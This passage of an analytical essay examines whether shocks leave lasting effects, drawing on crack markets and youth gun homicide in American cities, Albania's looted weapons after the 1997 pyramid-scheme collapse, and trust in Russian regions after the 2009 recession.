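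Evans, Garthwaite and Moore (2018), in *Guns and Violence*, explain why crack markets were so violent. Powder cocaine dealers usually arranged private sales with people they knew. Crack dealers sold to strangers in the open, so their income depended on holding a busy corner, and a rival gang could take that income by seizing the corner. In New York in 1988, 44 per cent of killings arising from the crack business were over territory, compared with 22 per cent for powder cocaine. As competition cut into profits, gangs opened markets in new cities, generally reaching the larger and nearer ones first.

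Only a minority of young Black men ever worked in the trade, so fights between dealers are unlikely to account for the whole rise in murder. Blumstein (1995) suggested in *Youth Violence, Guns, and the Illicit-Drug Industry* how the violence spread further. Dealers recruited teenagers, who would work for less than adults and faced lighter punishment. These recruits carried drugs and cash and could not call the police if they were robbed, so they carried guns. Other teenagers at the same schools and on the same streets then got guns, mainly for protection and partly for status. This defensive arming was driven by strategic complementarity, because each new gun gave others more reason to get one. Fights that would once have ended in minor injuries ended in shootings.

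National figures fitted this account. Between 1985 and 1992, the homicide rate among people aged 18 and under more than doubled. The number of homicides that juveniles committed with guns also more than doubled, while the number they committed by other means did not rise. Murder arrests of white juveniles rose by 80 per cent even though their drug arrests had not increased, which suggests that guns had spread beyond the drug trade. Drug arrests of non-white juveniles began to fall after 1989 but their murder arrests did not, and Blumstein concluded that guns are hard to remove from a community once they have spread. That last comparison covers only a few years, and drug arrests depend on the level of policing as well as on how many people are selling drugs.

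Blumstein also proposed a better test. Crack reached different cities at different times, so if his hypothesis was right, youth homicide should have risen in each city soon after the drug arrived.

### Murder rates seventeen years later

Evans and colleagues ran a test of this kind on the 57 largest metropolitan areas. Cocaine deaths were rare before crack, and only 30 American death certificates mentioned the drug between 1979 and 1981. The researchers therefore dated crack's arrival in a city to the first of two consecutive years with cocaine-related deaths. The dates range from 1982 to 1994.

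The study used difference-in-differences to compare the rates at which two groups were murdered, Black men and boys aged 15 to 24 and Black men aged 35 and over. It lined the cities up by the number of years before or after crack arrived in each. Nationally, the two groups' murder rates were almost the same from 1968 to 1984 and moved together. After crack arrived, the younger group's rate rose sharply while the older group's kept falling.

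The murder rate of young Black men rose by as much as 129 per cent relative to that of older men, according to the paper's introduction. The detailed results, however, show a peak of about 111 per cent, ten or eleven years after crack arrived. Seventeen years after crack arrived, the rate was still 70 per cent higher than it would have been if it had followed the older men's. *Guns and Violence* (Garthwaite, Evans and Moore 2022), the journal version of the study, also reports that the rate doubled soon after crack arrived and was 70 per cent higher 17 years later.

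The 70 per cent compares young Black men's murder rate with the path set by the older men's rate, not with its own level before crack. In the 57 areas, the young men's rate almost doubled in the seven years after crack arrived and then fell by almost half, so it ended roughly where it had started. Over the same period, the older men's rate fell by 64 per cent. A gap of 70 per cent would arise if one group's rate returned to its starting point while the other's fell by 41 per cent. The lasting harm was therefore that young men missed out on a decline. Whether crack was responsible depends on whether their rate would otherwise have fallen along with the older men's.

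The evidence for the early rise is stronger. Murders of young Black men had started to climb shortly before crack arrived, which would normally cast doubt on a study of this kind. But that increase came entirely from Miami, New York and Los Angeles, where gangs were already fighting over powder cocaine, and leaving those cities out barely changes the estimates for the years after crack arrived.

Evans and colleagues attribute nearly 970 murders in 2010 to the lasting effect of the crack markets. That is about 6 per cent of all murders in the country that year and 40 per cent of murders of young Black men.

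### Three tests of the gun explanation

Nobody recorded how many young men in each city had guns in the 1980s and 1990s, so Evans and colleagues looked for indirect signs that guns had become more common and made quarrels deadlier.

The researchers first examined killings within families and between partners, because these have little to do with control of drug territory. The data came from police reports to the FBI, which lack information about the killer in roughly a third of cases. Sixteen years after crack arrived, the rate at which young Black men killed relatives or partners with guns was nearly 150 per cent higher than the trend among older Black men would predict. The rate of such killings by other means showed no lasting change. If crack had simply made young men more violent at home, stabbings and beatings should have increased as well, so guns may explain why domestic quarrels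 became more deadly. Outside the home, killings rose both with and without guns, which suggests that something besides guns was making young men more violent there.

The second test used suicides. Many people attempt suicide on impulse, and most attempts with a gun are fatal, so the share of suicides that involve guns depends heavily on how many people have access to one. In the 57 areas, this share correlated at 0.83 with the proportion of adults who said in a 2001 survey that there was a gun in their home. Among young Black men, guns accounted for 59 per cent of suicides in the year crack arrived and 76 per cent ten years later. Relative to older Black men, the share was still 16.7 percentage points higher after 16 or 17 years.

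The share of suicides by gun is better for comparing places than for tracking changes over time. *The Demand for Protection and the Persistently High Rates of Gun Violence* (Evans and Kotowski, 2022) compared the change in each state's gun ownership between two pairs of surveys about twelve years apart with the change in its share of suicides by gun. The correlation was only 0.29, perhaps partly because the survey samples were small. Among teenagers, Evans and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.6 between ten-year changes in gun carrying and in gun suicides.

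For the third test, the researchers split the cities at the median rise in the gun share of young Black men's suicides. Before crack arrived, the two groups had broadly similar murder rates. Eight years after it arrived, the murder rate for young Black men was nearly 40 per cent higher in the above-median cities, and after 17 years it was about 50 per cent higher. The gap kept widening because the rate levelled off at around 130 per 100,000 in those cities but continued to fall in the others. Among older Black men, the gap was only 16 per cent at the end.

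This is the most striking of the three results, but the direction of causation is uncertain. The researchers sorted the cities by a change in the gun share that could have come at any time in the 17 years after crack arrived. If violence stayed high in some cities for an unrelated reason, such as weak policing, young men there would have had more reason to keep guns, and those cities would have ended up in the high-gun group anyway.

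### Killing first

Fear can also affect the decision to shoot. O'Flaherty and Sethi (2010), in *Peaceable Kingdoms and War Zones*, studied Newark, New Jersey, where murders rose from 58 in 2000 to 105 in 2006. They argue that many killers there acted because they expected their victims to kill them otherwise. Such *pre-emption* can drive the murder rate far above what greed, jealousy or revenge alone would produce.

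In their model, two people have a quarrel in which either is equally likely to get the first shot, and an armed person who survives it can shoot back. Let λ be the danger, meaning the chance that an opponent would kill somebody who had no weapon. Let δ be what a person would lose by dying, and γ what he would lose by killing, including guilt and the risk of prison. He gains by arming himself if

γ < δλ / (2 − λ)

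If δ is 20 and the danger is 0.18, people arm only if killing someone would leave them worse off by less than about 2. That threshold rises to 8.6 when the danger is 0.6, and the people who arm make the city more dangerous for everyone else.

Each person can also spend more on a deadlier weapon or put more effort into killing. In one of O'Flaherty and Sethi's numerical examples, the average of γ across the city is 1.03, and the danger can settle at either 0.18 or 0.60. If the average slips to 1.02, perhaps because the police are solving fewer murders, the calmer state disappears and the danger jumps to 0.60. Restoring the average to 1.03 does not bring the danger back down. Solving the same equations for other values shows that the average would have to rise to about 3.04 before the violent state disappeared. Reversing the effect of a 0.01 drop therefore takes a rise of about 2, whereas the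 armed town described earlier could be disarmed with about as much force as it took to arm it.

In the model, murders rise faster than shootings, because frightened people choose deadlier methods and because killing an opponent stops him from shooting back. This fits well with the evidence from Newark, where shooting incidents fell by about 9 per cent between 2000 and 2007 while gun murders rose from 41 to 84. Among incidents in which a bullet hit somebody, the share that ended in death rose from 14 to 24 per cent. Judging from autopsies and police logs, shooters used larger calibres, fired more shots per incident and aimed better. A new supply of powerful guns would not by itself explain the better aim.

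It is less certain what started the rise. O'Flaherty and Sethi point to several failures of criminal justice at about the same time, including a fall in murder arrests in Essex County, which contains Newark, from 81 per 100 murders in 1998 to 46 in 2005. Based on an estimate from New York, the part of that fall between 2000 and 2006 should have raised murders by about 12 per cent, but they rose by 81 per cent. Pre-emption could have amplified the effect of a small cause, though unmeasured causes might also have contributed to the gap.

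Newark is less helpful as evidence about crack. Its murders fell from 1980 until about 2000, with no obvious interruption when crack arrived. The number of victims then rose, most of all among men over thirty, and O'Flaherty and Sethi doubt that the spread of guns had much to do with this later rise. They do think pre-emption could have played a significant part in the national rise of the 1980s. The economist Morgan Williams also finds support for pre-emption in how unequally homicide changed across racial groups as firearms became easier to get.

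### A stock of guns or a habit of carrying them

The harm may have lasted after the crack markets shrank because the guns remained, or because gun carrying had become self-reinforcing, with young men carrying guns because other young men did. Evans and colleagues say that their results fit either explanation.

Scarring is an unlikely explanation. Seventeen years after crack reached a city, men aged 15 to 24 had been at most seven when it arrived, and some had not been born. They are newcomers, like the family that moved to the imagined town after the phone scams. They could be responding to how their neighbours behave now, or simply acquiring guns left over from the shock, since a teenager with no particular fear of his neighbours may still get an old pistol if it is cheap.

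Murder fell too quickly in the 1990s for the cause to be old guns wearing out. Nationally, the murder rate of young Black men dropped from 164 per 100,000 in 1993 to 84 in 1999, and a well-made pistol lasts far longer than six years. New laws in 1994 required background checks on buyers at licensed dealers and banned some semi-automatic weapons, but as Evans and colleagues note, these affected only the flow of new guns. People must have become less inclined to carry or use the guns they had. Wintemute, a physician who studies firearm violence, describes demand falling along with crime. American production of semi-automatic pistols fell by 56 per cent between 1993 and 1999 as potential buyers felt less need for protection, which shows that defensive arming can reverse.

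From about 2000 the decline stalled, and the rate stayed near 65 for several years. Behaviour may also explain this plateau. In a 2017 survey of young adults on the south and west sides of Chicago, nearly all of them Black, a third said they carried a gun, about the same proportion as in a survey of inner-city youths at the height of the crack years. Of those who carried one, 93 per cent gave self-protection as a reason. Evans and Kotowski, who discuss both surveys, model how a temporary rise in the usefulness of guns for crime could have led to such a result.

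Their model allows for two motives. A gun is worth x to its carrier when he meets someone who is armed and aggressive, and y when he meets anyone else. If p is the share of people who carry and α is the chance that a carrier turns aggressive, a person carries when

αp × x + (1 − αp) × y ≥ 0

Someone with no criminal purpose might have x = 3 and y = −1. He carries a gun once αp exceeds one quarter, so if half of carriers turn aggressive, he must believe that more than half the people around him are armed. A robber with negative x and positive y reacts in the opposite way, leaving his gun at home when he expects his victims to shoot back. Where many people are like this robber, more guns discourage further carrying.

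When most people who carry guns do so for protection, carrying in the model can settle at either a low or a high level, as in the threshold model of the armed town. Evans and Kotowski find that carrying responds more strongly to how useful guns are for crime than to how well they protect, even though most carriers want protection. They also find that correcting young men's overestimates of how many others carry is unlikely to help much. Because they built the model to explain the persistence, the persistence isn't evidence that the model is right.

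The surveys don't establish a second resting point either, since young men can carry guns because others do even if there is only one. The different paths of the high-gun and low-gun cities look more like two resting points, with violence levelling off at one and continuing to fall towards the other. But the researchers sorted the cities after the event, and the share of suicides committed with guns doesn't distinguish guns kept at home from guns carried in public. There is good evidence that crack increased access to guns, fairly good evidence that fear kept people carrying them, and weak evidence on whether cities had crossed a tipping threshold.

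### Other explanations for the lasting gap

The drug trade never fully ended. Crack lost favour with younger users, and the share of arrested juveniles in Detroit who used it fell from 45 per cent in 1987 to 5 per cent in 1996. But many older users carried on, and dealers moved indoors, where they reached known customers by pager and later by disposable phone. Fights over corners became less common because corners mattered less. Some violence from the trade continued, so the trade may still explain part of the gap. The domestic killings are evidence that it doesn't explain the whole gap, but they are weaker evidence than they might seem, since a man who still sells drugs probably keeps a gun at home and can use it in a family quarrel.

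Older Black men may also be a poor guide to what would have happened to younger ones. The two groups followed similar paths before 1984, but they might not have continued to do so for another 25 years. Evans and colleagues ran the same comparisons for white men, which provide a useful check.

| Group, compared with men of the same race aged 35 and over | Murder rate 10 to 17 years after crack arrived | Gun share of suicides at the end of the study |
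|---|---|---|
| Black men aged 15 to 24 | Up about 111% at the peak, 70% at the end | Up 16.7 points |
| Black men aged 25 to 34 | Up about 25% | Up 11.5 points |
| White men aged 15 to 24 | Up 85% to 123% | Down 8.8 points |

Young white men had much lower murder rates to begin with, but the relative rise among them was at least as large and lasted as long. The share of their suicides that involved guns fell over the same years, and Evans and colleagues accept that gun availability cannot explain why murder stayed high in this group. Whatever did explain it may also have affected young Black men, in which case the 70 per cent overstates the lasting effect of guns. The murder rate of young Black women rose by 26 per cent at the peak, relative to that of older Black women, but the effect had disappeared by the end of the study, so crack's effects did not last for everyone who lived near the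 markets.

Policing and imprisonment also changed a great deal over the period. The main estimates control for each city's income, employment and welfare payments, but not for police numbers or prison sentences. They also remove national changes that affected young and older men equally. But if long sentences kept many of the most violent men of the crack years in prison into middle age, murders among older men would have fallen for a reason unrelated to guns, and the gap between young and older men would have widened.

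Because crack reached cities in different years, a national change in prison policy can't explain why murder jumped in one city in 1984 and in another in 1990. But seventeen years after crack's arrival was somewhere between 1999 and 2011, depending on the city, and by then every city had long had crack and had been through the same national changes. The study therefore gives much stronger evidence about the rise in murder than about the plateau, which is the part that matters for hysteresis.

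### The gun-buying surge and the fall in murder

Americans bought guns in exceptional numbers in 2020 and 2021, during the pandemic and a period of protest and unrest. The national murder rate also rose by about a third in one year, from 5.0 per 100,000 people in 2019 to 6.6 in 2020, according to the FBI's *UCR Summary of Reported Crimes in the Nation, 2025* (2026). Among young Black men, Evans and Kotowski report that the rate rose from 77 to 108. A reader of the crack study might reasonably have expected murder rates to stay high for a generation.

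The national murder rate was still 6.6 per 100,000 people in 2022, but it fell to 6.0 in 2023, 5.1 in 2024 and 4.1 in 2025. (The FBI's estimate for 2021 is not comparable, because too few police agencies reported that year.) The 2025 rate ties 1955 and 1956 for the lowest since the FBI's estimates began in 1936. Murders fell another 23 per cent in the first half of 2026 compared with the same months of 2025, according to preliminary figures. In Michigan Public's *U.S. murder rate approaches a record low* (2026), the crime analyst Jeff Asher points out that older death records, which count all homicides, show slightly lower rates than 2025's in a few years of the 1950s. Another large drop would make 2026 the lowest year in those records too.

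The United States had no national buy-back or confiscation in these years, so most of the guns bought in 2020 and 2021 are presumably still in private hands. Murder nevertheless fell by 38 per cent from its peak in three years, to well below its level before the rise, so a larger stock of guns is evidently not enough to keep murder high.

The episode is a weaker test of the equilibrium explanation, because the two waves of arming may have involved different people and different uses. A householder who buys a pistol and locks it in a bedroom has little effect on whether a teenager across town feels safe without one. Crack markets led young men who met each other every day to carry guns, and in such a group one person's decision to carry should have the strongest effect on another's. The same question of who ends up with the guns and whether they carry them applies to looted weapons, such as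 those that Albanians took from army depots in 1997.

It is also unclear what brought murder down. Gettysburg Connection reported that Adam Gelb, president of the Council on Criminal Justice, says the causes are hard to identify because changes in criminal justice policy, technology, the economy and social behaviour overlapped so much. The council's figures show that murder fell in 31 of 35 cities in 2025. Under the model of pre-emption, murder can fall as steeply as it rises, because each person who becomes less afraid makes others safer. But murder could also fall steeply in many cities at once if the same outside change helped them all.

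The national murder rate can also fall while young Black men, the group in the crack study, remain far behind, as happened in the 1990s. If they made up the same share of murder victims in 2025 as in 2020, their rate would have been about 67 per 100,000, close to the plateau of the 2000s. That would mean the surge of 2020 had faded but the older gap remained. A further fall of 23 per cent over the whole of 2026 would take their rate to about 52, no higher than in 1984, before crack reached most cities. Even then, young Black men could remain far more likely than older ones to be murdered, but it would be hard to argue that crack had permanently raised their rate.

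## Albania after the pyramid schemes collapsed in 1997

In 1997, people in Albania looted about half a million military weapons within a few weeks, after the collapse of fraudulent investment schemes that had taken savings from up to half the population. In American cities, by contrast, guns spread over several years and mainly among young men. Homicides in Albania fell back to their earlier level within about four years, although many of the looted guns were never recovered.

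### How the schemes grew and failed

A pyramid scheme pays its earlier investors with money from later ones. In late 1996 Albania's largest scheme, VEFA, offered 8 per cent a month. At that rate a debt grows to two and a half times its size in a year, so the scheme must keep finding more new money or default. *The Rise and Fall of the Pyramid Schemes in Albania* (Jarvis, 2000), an International Monetary Fund (IMF) study, explains why so many people accepted such offers. Albania had begun to leave communism only in 1991, and few people had experience of markets. A payment between two state banks could take more than fifteen days. Useful informal lenders also charged and paid high interest, and for a long time neither the government nor the IMF could tell them apart from the frauds. Several schemes gave money to the ruling Democratic Party's 1996 election campaign, and some investors believed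 the state stood behind them.

New schemes with no real business then pushed up the rates. In November 1996 one of them, Xhafferi, promised to triple deposits in three months. People sold their houses and farmers sold their livestock to invest. By then the schemes owed $1.2 billion on paper, nearly half of Albania's annual output. Jarvis counts about 1.7 million depositors in a country of 3.3 million, though some people probably invested in more than one scheme.

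On 19 November 1996 a scheme called Sude stopped paying, and people stopped depositing money in the other schemes. In January 1997 Gjallica, a large scheme in the southern city of Vlore, went bankrupt. Riots began there and spread. The government froze the bank accounts of two schemes and was later able to repay their depositors about half of what they were owed, but it refused to cover losses from public funds. It had little authority left, partly because many Albanians thought it had rigged the 1996 election. Poorly paid soldiers went home to defend their families or joined attacks on state buildings.

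The government resigned on 8 March. By the middle of the month, rioters in the south and supporters of President Sali Berisha in the north were emptying armouries. An Italian-led force arrived in the spring, and a newly elected government took office in July, by which time about 2,000 people had died. The usual count of looted firearms is 549,775, or one for every six Albanians, but Jarvis puts the number of weapons at almost a million.

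### Why households took guns

Some of the looters wanted to fight or steal. *Disaggregating Opportunities* (Gledhill, 2018) describes criminal gangs, rebel committees in the south, militias loyal to Berisha, and groups that formed to protect their own neighbourhoods. Many households wanted only to protect themselves. *From Exchanging Weapons for Development to Security Sector Reform in Albania* (Mugumya, 2004) reports on focus groups that a United Nations research institute held in three communities in November 2003. Men near the northern border recalled a "human wave" of arming, in which each man reasoned that he should have a gun if his neighbour had one. Their area had no armoury, so they bought guns from people who had raided armouries elsewhere.

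Albanians had good reason to be afraid, since robberies and abductions were common and the police had stopped working. The guns added to the danger by making even small quarrels deadly. The armed town in the threshold model faced the same two dangers. But the open armouries also made guns almost free, so a household could take one to sell or because everyone else was taking them. An official in Elbasan said he had owned a pistol and an AK-47, his wife had owned another AK-47, and they had wondered why they needed them all.

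The men's groups generally agreed that the human wave had mattered more than any real threat, and Mugumya suggests this may be why people later gave up their guns so easily. However, the men were speaking more than six years after the riots and may have forgotten how frightened they had been.

Villagers feared that if they surrendered all their weapons, a village that had kept its own would attack them. Men at the border thought the whole community should hand in its guns at the same time, which is also the remedy for a self-reinforcing equilibrium. Owners had other reasons to keep their guns. Some expected the police to arrest them, and those who had bought their guns wanted their money back.

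### Collecting the weapons

A 1998 law offered amnesty to people who surrendered looted weapons. The United Nations then ran three collection programmes, which rewarded communities with roads, water supplies or school repairs instead of paying individuals. *You Have Removed the Devil From Our Door* (Faltas and Paes, 2003) calculates that these programmes recovered about 20,000 weapons at an average cost of 389 dollars each, including the public works.

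In the third programme, communities competed for the rewards. Police in the seven prefectures outside it collected similar numbers of weapons without offering rewards. Faltas and Paes think the programme's publicity may have helped there too, but the rewards may also have made little difference. People handed in weapons fastest in the last weeks before 4 August 2002, when the amnesty was due to end and they expected prosecutions to begin. Prosecutions did not noticeably increase. The government broke up its collection teams, and parliament passed a new amnesty the following March.

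By 2005 the authorities had recovered nearly 223,000 guns, 41 per cent of those looted, according to the Global Initiative's *Unburying guns from Albania’s past*. An amnesty in 2017 brought in only about 1,600 more, and the police were still finding looted weapons in Tirana in April 2021. The government gave people until 2024 to surrender the rest, but nobody seemed sure how it would enforce the deadline, according to Taylor's *Up to 60% of Stolen Weapons in Albania Still Unaccounted for*.

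Officials told Mugumya's team that up to 200,000 of the missing guns had gone to support ethnic Albanians in neighbouring countries, including Kosovo. Holtom, Smith and Rynn estimate in *Turning the Page* (2005) that Albanian civilians still held another 200,000. These guns and those recovered by 2005 add up to more than the number looted, so at least one figure is too high or some of the weapons came from elsewhere.

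The guns that people kept were probably more useful than the ones they gave up. Faltas and Paes note that the United Nations programmes received many broken rifles but hardly any pistols, which are easier to hide and better suited to crime or self-defence. The Global Initiative reports that most organised-crime killings since 1997 are believed to have involved looted guns, although no official statistics exist.

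Collecting guns may not reduce their number for good unless people also stop wanting to replace them. Small Arms Survey's *‘Gun Culture’ in Kosovo* recounts that the Ottoman army took 147,525 guns from the Albanian highlands in 1910 and that smugglers apparently restocked the region afterward.

### Deaths fell while guns remained

Deaths and weapons followed very different trends. The figures below come from UNODC's *Homicide in 207 Countries* (2013), which counts homicides of all kinds, and WHO's *Inter-country Comparison of Mortality for Selected Cause of Death* (2016), which counts killings with firearms or explosives.

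| Year | All homicides (UNODC) | Homicides with firearms or explosives (WHO) |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 248 | – |
| 1997 | 1,542 | – |
| 1998 | 573 | 591 |
| 1999 | 496 | 461 |
| 2000 | 275 | 111 |
| 2001 | 208 | 174 |
| 2004 | 119 | 97 |
| 2008 | 93 | 53 |
| 2011 | 142 | – |

The WHO and UNODC figures are hard to reconcile. For 1998, WHO has more gun killings than UNODC has killings of any kind, and for 2000 the gap is implausibly wide. But both sets of figures fall steeply. According to UNODC, homicides exceeded their 1996 level by about 1,300 in 1997, 325 in 1998, 248 in 1999 and 27 in 2000, and were below it by 2001. Holtom and colleagues also find that violent crime and firearm casualties had fallen since the late 1990s.

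If about 200,000 of the looted guns were still in civilian hands in 2005, their number had fallen by a little over 60 per cent since 1997, while annual homicides had fallen by more than 90 per cent. As in the United States after the gun sales of 2020 and 2021, a large number of guns was not enough to keep killings high.

One possible reason is that a hidden gun doesn't frighten the neighbours. Whether people arm themselves for defence depends on what they believe about those around them, so a rifle buried in a garden may do little to keep others arming, though it can still be dug up for a robbery or a feud. Rural men in Mugumya's focus groups thought that only two or three per cent of people still had stolen weapons, but local officials believed that a large share of the guns were still there.

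The guns may still have made some killings more likely. Firearms accounted for 79 per cent of homicides in 2001 and, according to UNODC's *Homicides and Gun Homicides in Albania* (2014), for 56 to 69 per cent in the years from 2005 to 2011. Without a figure from before 1997, it is impossible to say whether the looting raised that share. The decline in homicides also reversed for a time, with the number rising from 85 in 2009 to 157 in 2012. Research by Mireille Widmer and Irene Pavesi, reported by the news site Exit and using Albanian data up to 2011, found that violent deaths from firearms were rising while other violent deaths fell. The stock of looted guns was presumably not growing, so something else must have caused the rise, although the guns could have made it worse.

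Albania's homicide figures also leave out people killed abroad with Albanian guns. Jarvis describes the looted arms as a ready source of weapons for Albanian separatists in Kosovo, where war soon broke out. One of the men's groups said that most of the people who had raided the armouries had since moved to Western Europe. Part of Albania's recovery may therefore have come from weapons and gunmen leaving the country.

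### Trust in banks and in the state

The evidence on trust is much thinner, because none of these studies compares answers to the same survey question before and after 1997. Albanians' use of banks gives some indication. At the end of 1995, they held 64 leks in cash for every 100 in the banks. The figure rose to 81 in July 1997 but fell to 58 by December. During 1997, household savings in fixed-term lek accounts rose from 27 billion to 70 billion, an increase of about 80 per cent after inflation.

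Jarvis attributes this partly to interest rates above 30 per cent a year and partly to greater confidence in the banks, which had not run the schemes and may have looked safer after the schemes failed. No new pyramid schemes seem to have appeared in the next few years. Jarvis credits the refusal to compensate investors, but if people also remained suspicious of improbable returns, that would have been a healthy result of the fraud.

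Confidence in the government recovered more slowly. Jarvis writes that it was low for some years and that crime and corruption affected most people's lives. Faltas and Paes discuss a 2002 poll of 569 people, in which 38 per cent called the police efficient, but nobody did in Kukes, a northern prefecture near Kosovo. Protecting themselves and their families was by far the most common reason people gave for keeping a weapon, yet 77 per cent of respondents said nobody should have arms. Most said they had no weapons at home, but the amnesty had just expired, so admitting to an illegal gun meant confessing to a crime.

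This distrust may have had little to do with the schemes. Gledhill describes a society already full of mistrust in 1991, after the secret police had watched every part of life for decades. Albanians also distrusted their banks before 1997, which is one reason they turned to the schemes. A low rating for the police in 2002 could result from the fraud, the riots, or how the police had always behaved.

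### What the fraud contributed

Jarvis found that the schemes' direct effects on the economy were apparently limited. Output fell 7 per cent in 1997 and grew 8 per cent in 1998. The fraud ruined many families, but much of the money had moved from one Albanian to another, so the country lost far less than the investors did. The economic data are poor, and Jarvis could not separate the effects of lost savings from those of burned customs posts and closed factories. The breakdown of order caused the worst harm, including the deaths.

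The state had also broken down in 1991, without a comparable fraud. Soldiers deserted, the secret police disbanded, and early the next year the police chief called the situation anarchic. Attacks by individuals increased sharply, but armed groups did not form and there was no large-scale fighting. This contrast suggests that the fraud led to the armed groups and fighting in 1997, but does not prove it.

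Gledhill explains the contrast between 1991 and 1997 differently. In 1991 a few troops still guarded the armouries, and communist rule had left people too isolated to organise. By 1997 they had rebuilt ties through families, clans, political parties and criminal gangs, and the armouries were soon open. On this account, trust within groups made violence easier, because people are more willing to fight alongside those they know. A national rise in trust could therefore be harmful if it is mostly trust within groups.

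The fraud mattered because it gave a large part of the population the same grievance at the same moment. The schemes had attracted the most money in the south, where the government first lost control. Jusufi (2017), in *Albania's Transformation since 1997*, argues that their collapse was only the catalyst and that the deeper cause was the weak government of the early 1990s. Big pyramid schemes also failed in Russia and Romania in the 1990s without crowds emptying the armouries, but those schemes were smaller relative to the economy.

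Nobody can isolate the effect of the fraud from two crises in one country that differed in several ways, or observe how far homicide would have fallen without the looted guns. A difference-in-differences study could compare districts that lost similar savings but had different numbers of armouries nearby. That comparison would still be imperfect, because guns crossed district lines, as they did when the border villagers bought theirs, and the war in Kosovo affected the north far more than the south. The Madoff fraud in the United States is a better test of how fraud alone affects trust, because the state stayed intact.

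## Trust in Russia after the 2009 recession

Russia's recession of 2008 and 2009 was a simpler shock than Albania's crisis of 1997, when several shocks came at once and it is hard to say which did most harm to trust. The recession also had a clear end. Russian output fell 8 per cent in 2009, the largest drop in the G20 group of major economies, and was back at its 2008 level by the end of 2011. Ananyev and Guriev (2019), in *Effect of Income on Trust*, found that generalized trust fell with incomes but did not fully recover with them. Earlier versions of the paper included a more striking result, that trust recovered in some regions but stayed low in others, as it might if trust had a tipping threshold.

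### Using Soviet industry to isolate the effect of income

Ananyev and Guriev needed a reason for incomes to fall that was unrelated to how much local people trusted each other in 2008. Comparing regions that became poorer with regions that didn't would not be enough to show that lost income reduced trust. People who distrust each other lend, hire and trade less, so a fall in trust can itself damage a regional economy. Something else, such as a corrupt local government, could also harm both trust and the economy.

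Ananyev and Guriev traced regional differences in the recession's severity partly to the decisions of Soviet planners. In the Lipetsk region, for example, steel accounts for 70 per cent of manufacturing, largely because of a plant that dates from 1934, according to a 2013 draft of their paper *Effect of Income on Trust*. In a recession, firms put off buying steel and machinery while households go on buying food. Russian investment fell by more than half during the crisis, but consumption fell by only 6 per cent. The price of oil also dropped by about two-thirds. Output fell by 20 per cent in the worst-hit quarter of regions and grew by 1 per cent in the least affected quarter.

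Ananyev and Guriev used the share of each region's population that worked in oil and gas, metals or industrial machinery in 1989 to predict how much income the region would lose twenty years later. They then compared the change in trust with the predicted loss instead of the actual one. This isolates the effect of income if Soviet-era industry influenced the change in trust only through income. The assumption would fail if, for example, layoffs also reduced trust by separating coworkers who had known each other for years.

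By this method, Ananyev and Guriev found that a 10 per cent fall in income reduced trust by 5 percentage points, as they report in *Crisis and Trust*, a summary of the study. Their other summary, *Crises and trust*, reports that each extra percentage point of manufacturing in a region's output was associated with an extra 0.4 per cent fall in output. A region where manufacturing made up 35 per cent of the economy would therefore have lost about 10 per cent more of its output than one where it made up 10 per cent, and its trust would have fallen about 5 percentage points further.

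But trust fell much further nationally than this estimate can explain. The share of Russians who said most people can be trusted dropped from 34 per cent in the second quarter of 2008 to 19 per cent in 2009. An 8 per cent fall in income should have lowered trust by 4 points, and even the 20 per cent fall in the worst-hit regions should have lowered it by only 10. The rest of the 15-point drop could reflect alarm that spread equally through every region, which a comparison between regions can't detect. The 34 per cent figure may also have been unusually high.

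### The 2014 survey

In April 2014, when the economy was larger than before the crisis, Ananyev and Guriev had the trust question asked again in the same regions. Trust was 1.5 points above its 2008 level in regions where it had fallen moderately in 2009, but still 10 points below in regions where it had fallen sharply.

Regions that lost a little trust gradually returned to their old level, while those that lost a lot seem to have settled at a lower one. This looks like the threshold model of the armed town, with wariness in place of guns. Ananyev and Guriev conclude that in a recession governments should concentrate support on places where incomes, and therefore trust, are likely to fall most. The case for doing so is much stronger if there is a threshold, because a little well-timed support could prevent a loss of trust that would not reverse on its own.

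But a tipping threshold depends on how low trust gets, and Ananyev and Guriev grouped the regions by how far it fell. A region where trust dropped from 37 to 22 per cent would have had a larger fall than one where it dropped from 20 to 15, but would still be more trusting. Regions clustering around two different levels of trust in 2014, with few in between, would be evidence of two stable states.

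### How survey error can imitate a threshold

Grouping regions by their measured fall in trust creates a further problem, regression to the mean. If a region's 2008 figure was too high by chance, trust there will seem to have fallen a lot, and it will seem not to have recovered when a later survey gives a more accurate figure.

Suppose two regions are identical. In both, the true level of trust is 34 per cent in 2008, 19 per cent in 2009 and 30 per cent in 2014. The later surveys are accurate, but by chance the 2008 survey overstates trust in one region and understates it in the other.

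| | Region with 2008 figure too high | Region with 2008 figure too low |
|---|---|---|
| Measured trust, 2008 | 40 | 28.5 |
| Measured trust, 2009 | 19 | 19 |
| Measured trust, 2014 | 30 | 30 |
| Apparent fall, 2008 to 2009 | 21 | 9.5 |
| 2014 compared with 2008 | 10 below | 1.5 above |

The last row matches what Ananyev and Guriev found, although neither region has tipped and both are recovering at the same speed.

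The example needs errors of about 6 points, which is larger than ordinary sampling error. *Who to Help?* (Borisova, Govorun and colleagues, 2015), which used data from the same pollster, reports that the surveys covered about 500 people in each region. With 500 people picked at random, a figure of 34 per cent is typically off by about 2 points. If trust had fallen by the same amount everywhere and the regions were split into two equal groups by their measured fall, sampling error alone would produce a gap of about 2.6 points between the groups in 2014. The actual gap was 11.5 points. The true errors were probably larger than random sampling would give, because the pollster chose towns first and then households within them, and people in the same town tend to answer alike. Doubling the errors would give a gap of about 5 points.

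Sampling error therefore probably explains part of the contrast but not all of it. Brief, real changes in local mood would have the same effect. A region where people felt unusually cheerful in the spring of 2008 would show a large fall in 2009 and an incomplete recovery, even if the survey measured mood exactly.

One remedy would be to sort the regions by their Soviet-era industry, which cannot depend on who answered a survey in 2008. Another would be to compare trust in 2014 with trust measured in a survey from before 2008.

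### Whether 2008 was a normal year

The same pollster, the Public Opinion Foundation, also asked the question in September 2007, and Ananyev and Guriev used the answers in their 2013 draft. On average, 18 per cent of people said that most people can be trusted, compared with 19 per cent in March 2009, in the middle of the recession. Trust therefore did not fall nationally between 2007 and 2009, and the unusual figure is the 34 per cent recorded between those surveys.

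A separate series from the Higher School of Economics (HSE), a Moscow university that has monitored trust since 2006, supports this. Its figure stayed between 17 and 19 per cent until 2014, according to the Roscongress Foundation's *Has Trust in Russian Society Changed During Pandemic* (2020). *The impact of trust on Russians' participation in charities* (Mersianova and Korneeva, 2017) also finds little variation between 2009 and 2015.

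If the 2008 figure was about 10 points too high in every region, the regions that seemed not to have recovered by 2014, when they were still 10 points below it, had returned to normal, and the others had risen well above normal. The two groups would still differ, but that difference is the part of the result that regression to the mean is most likely to have distorted.

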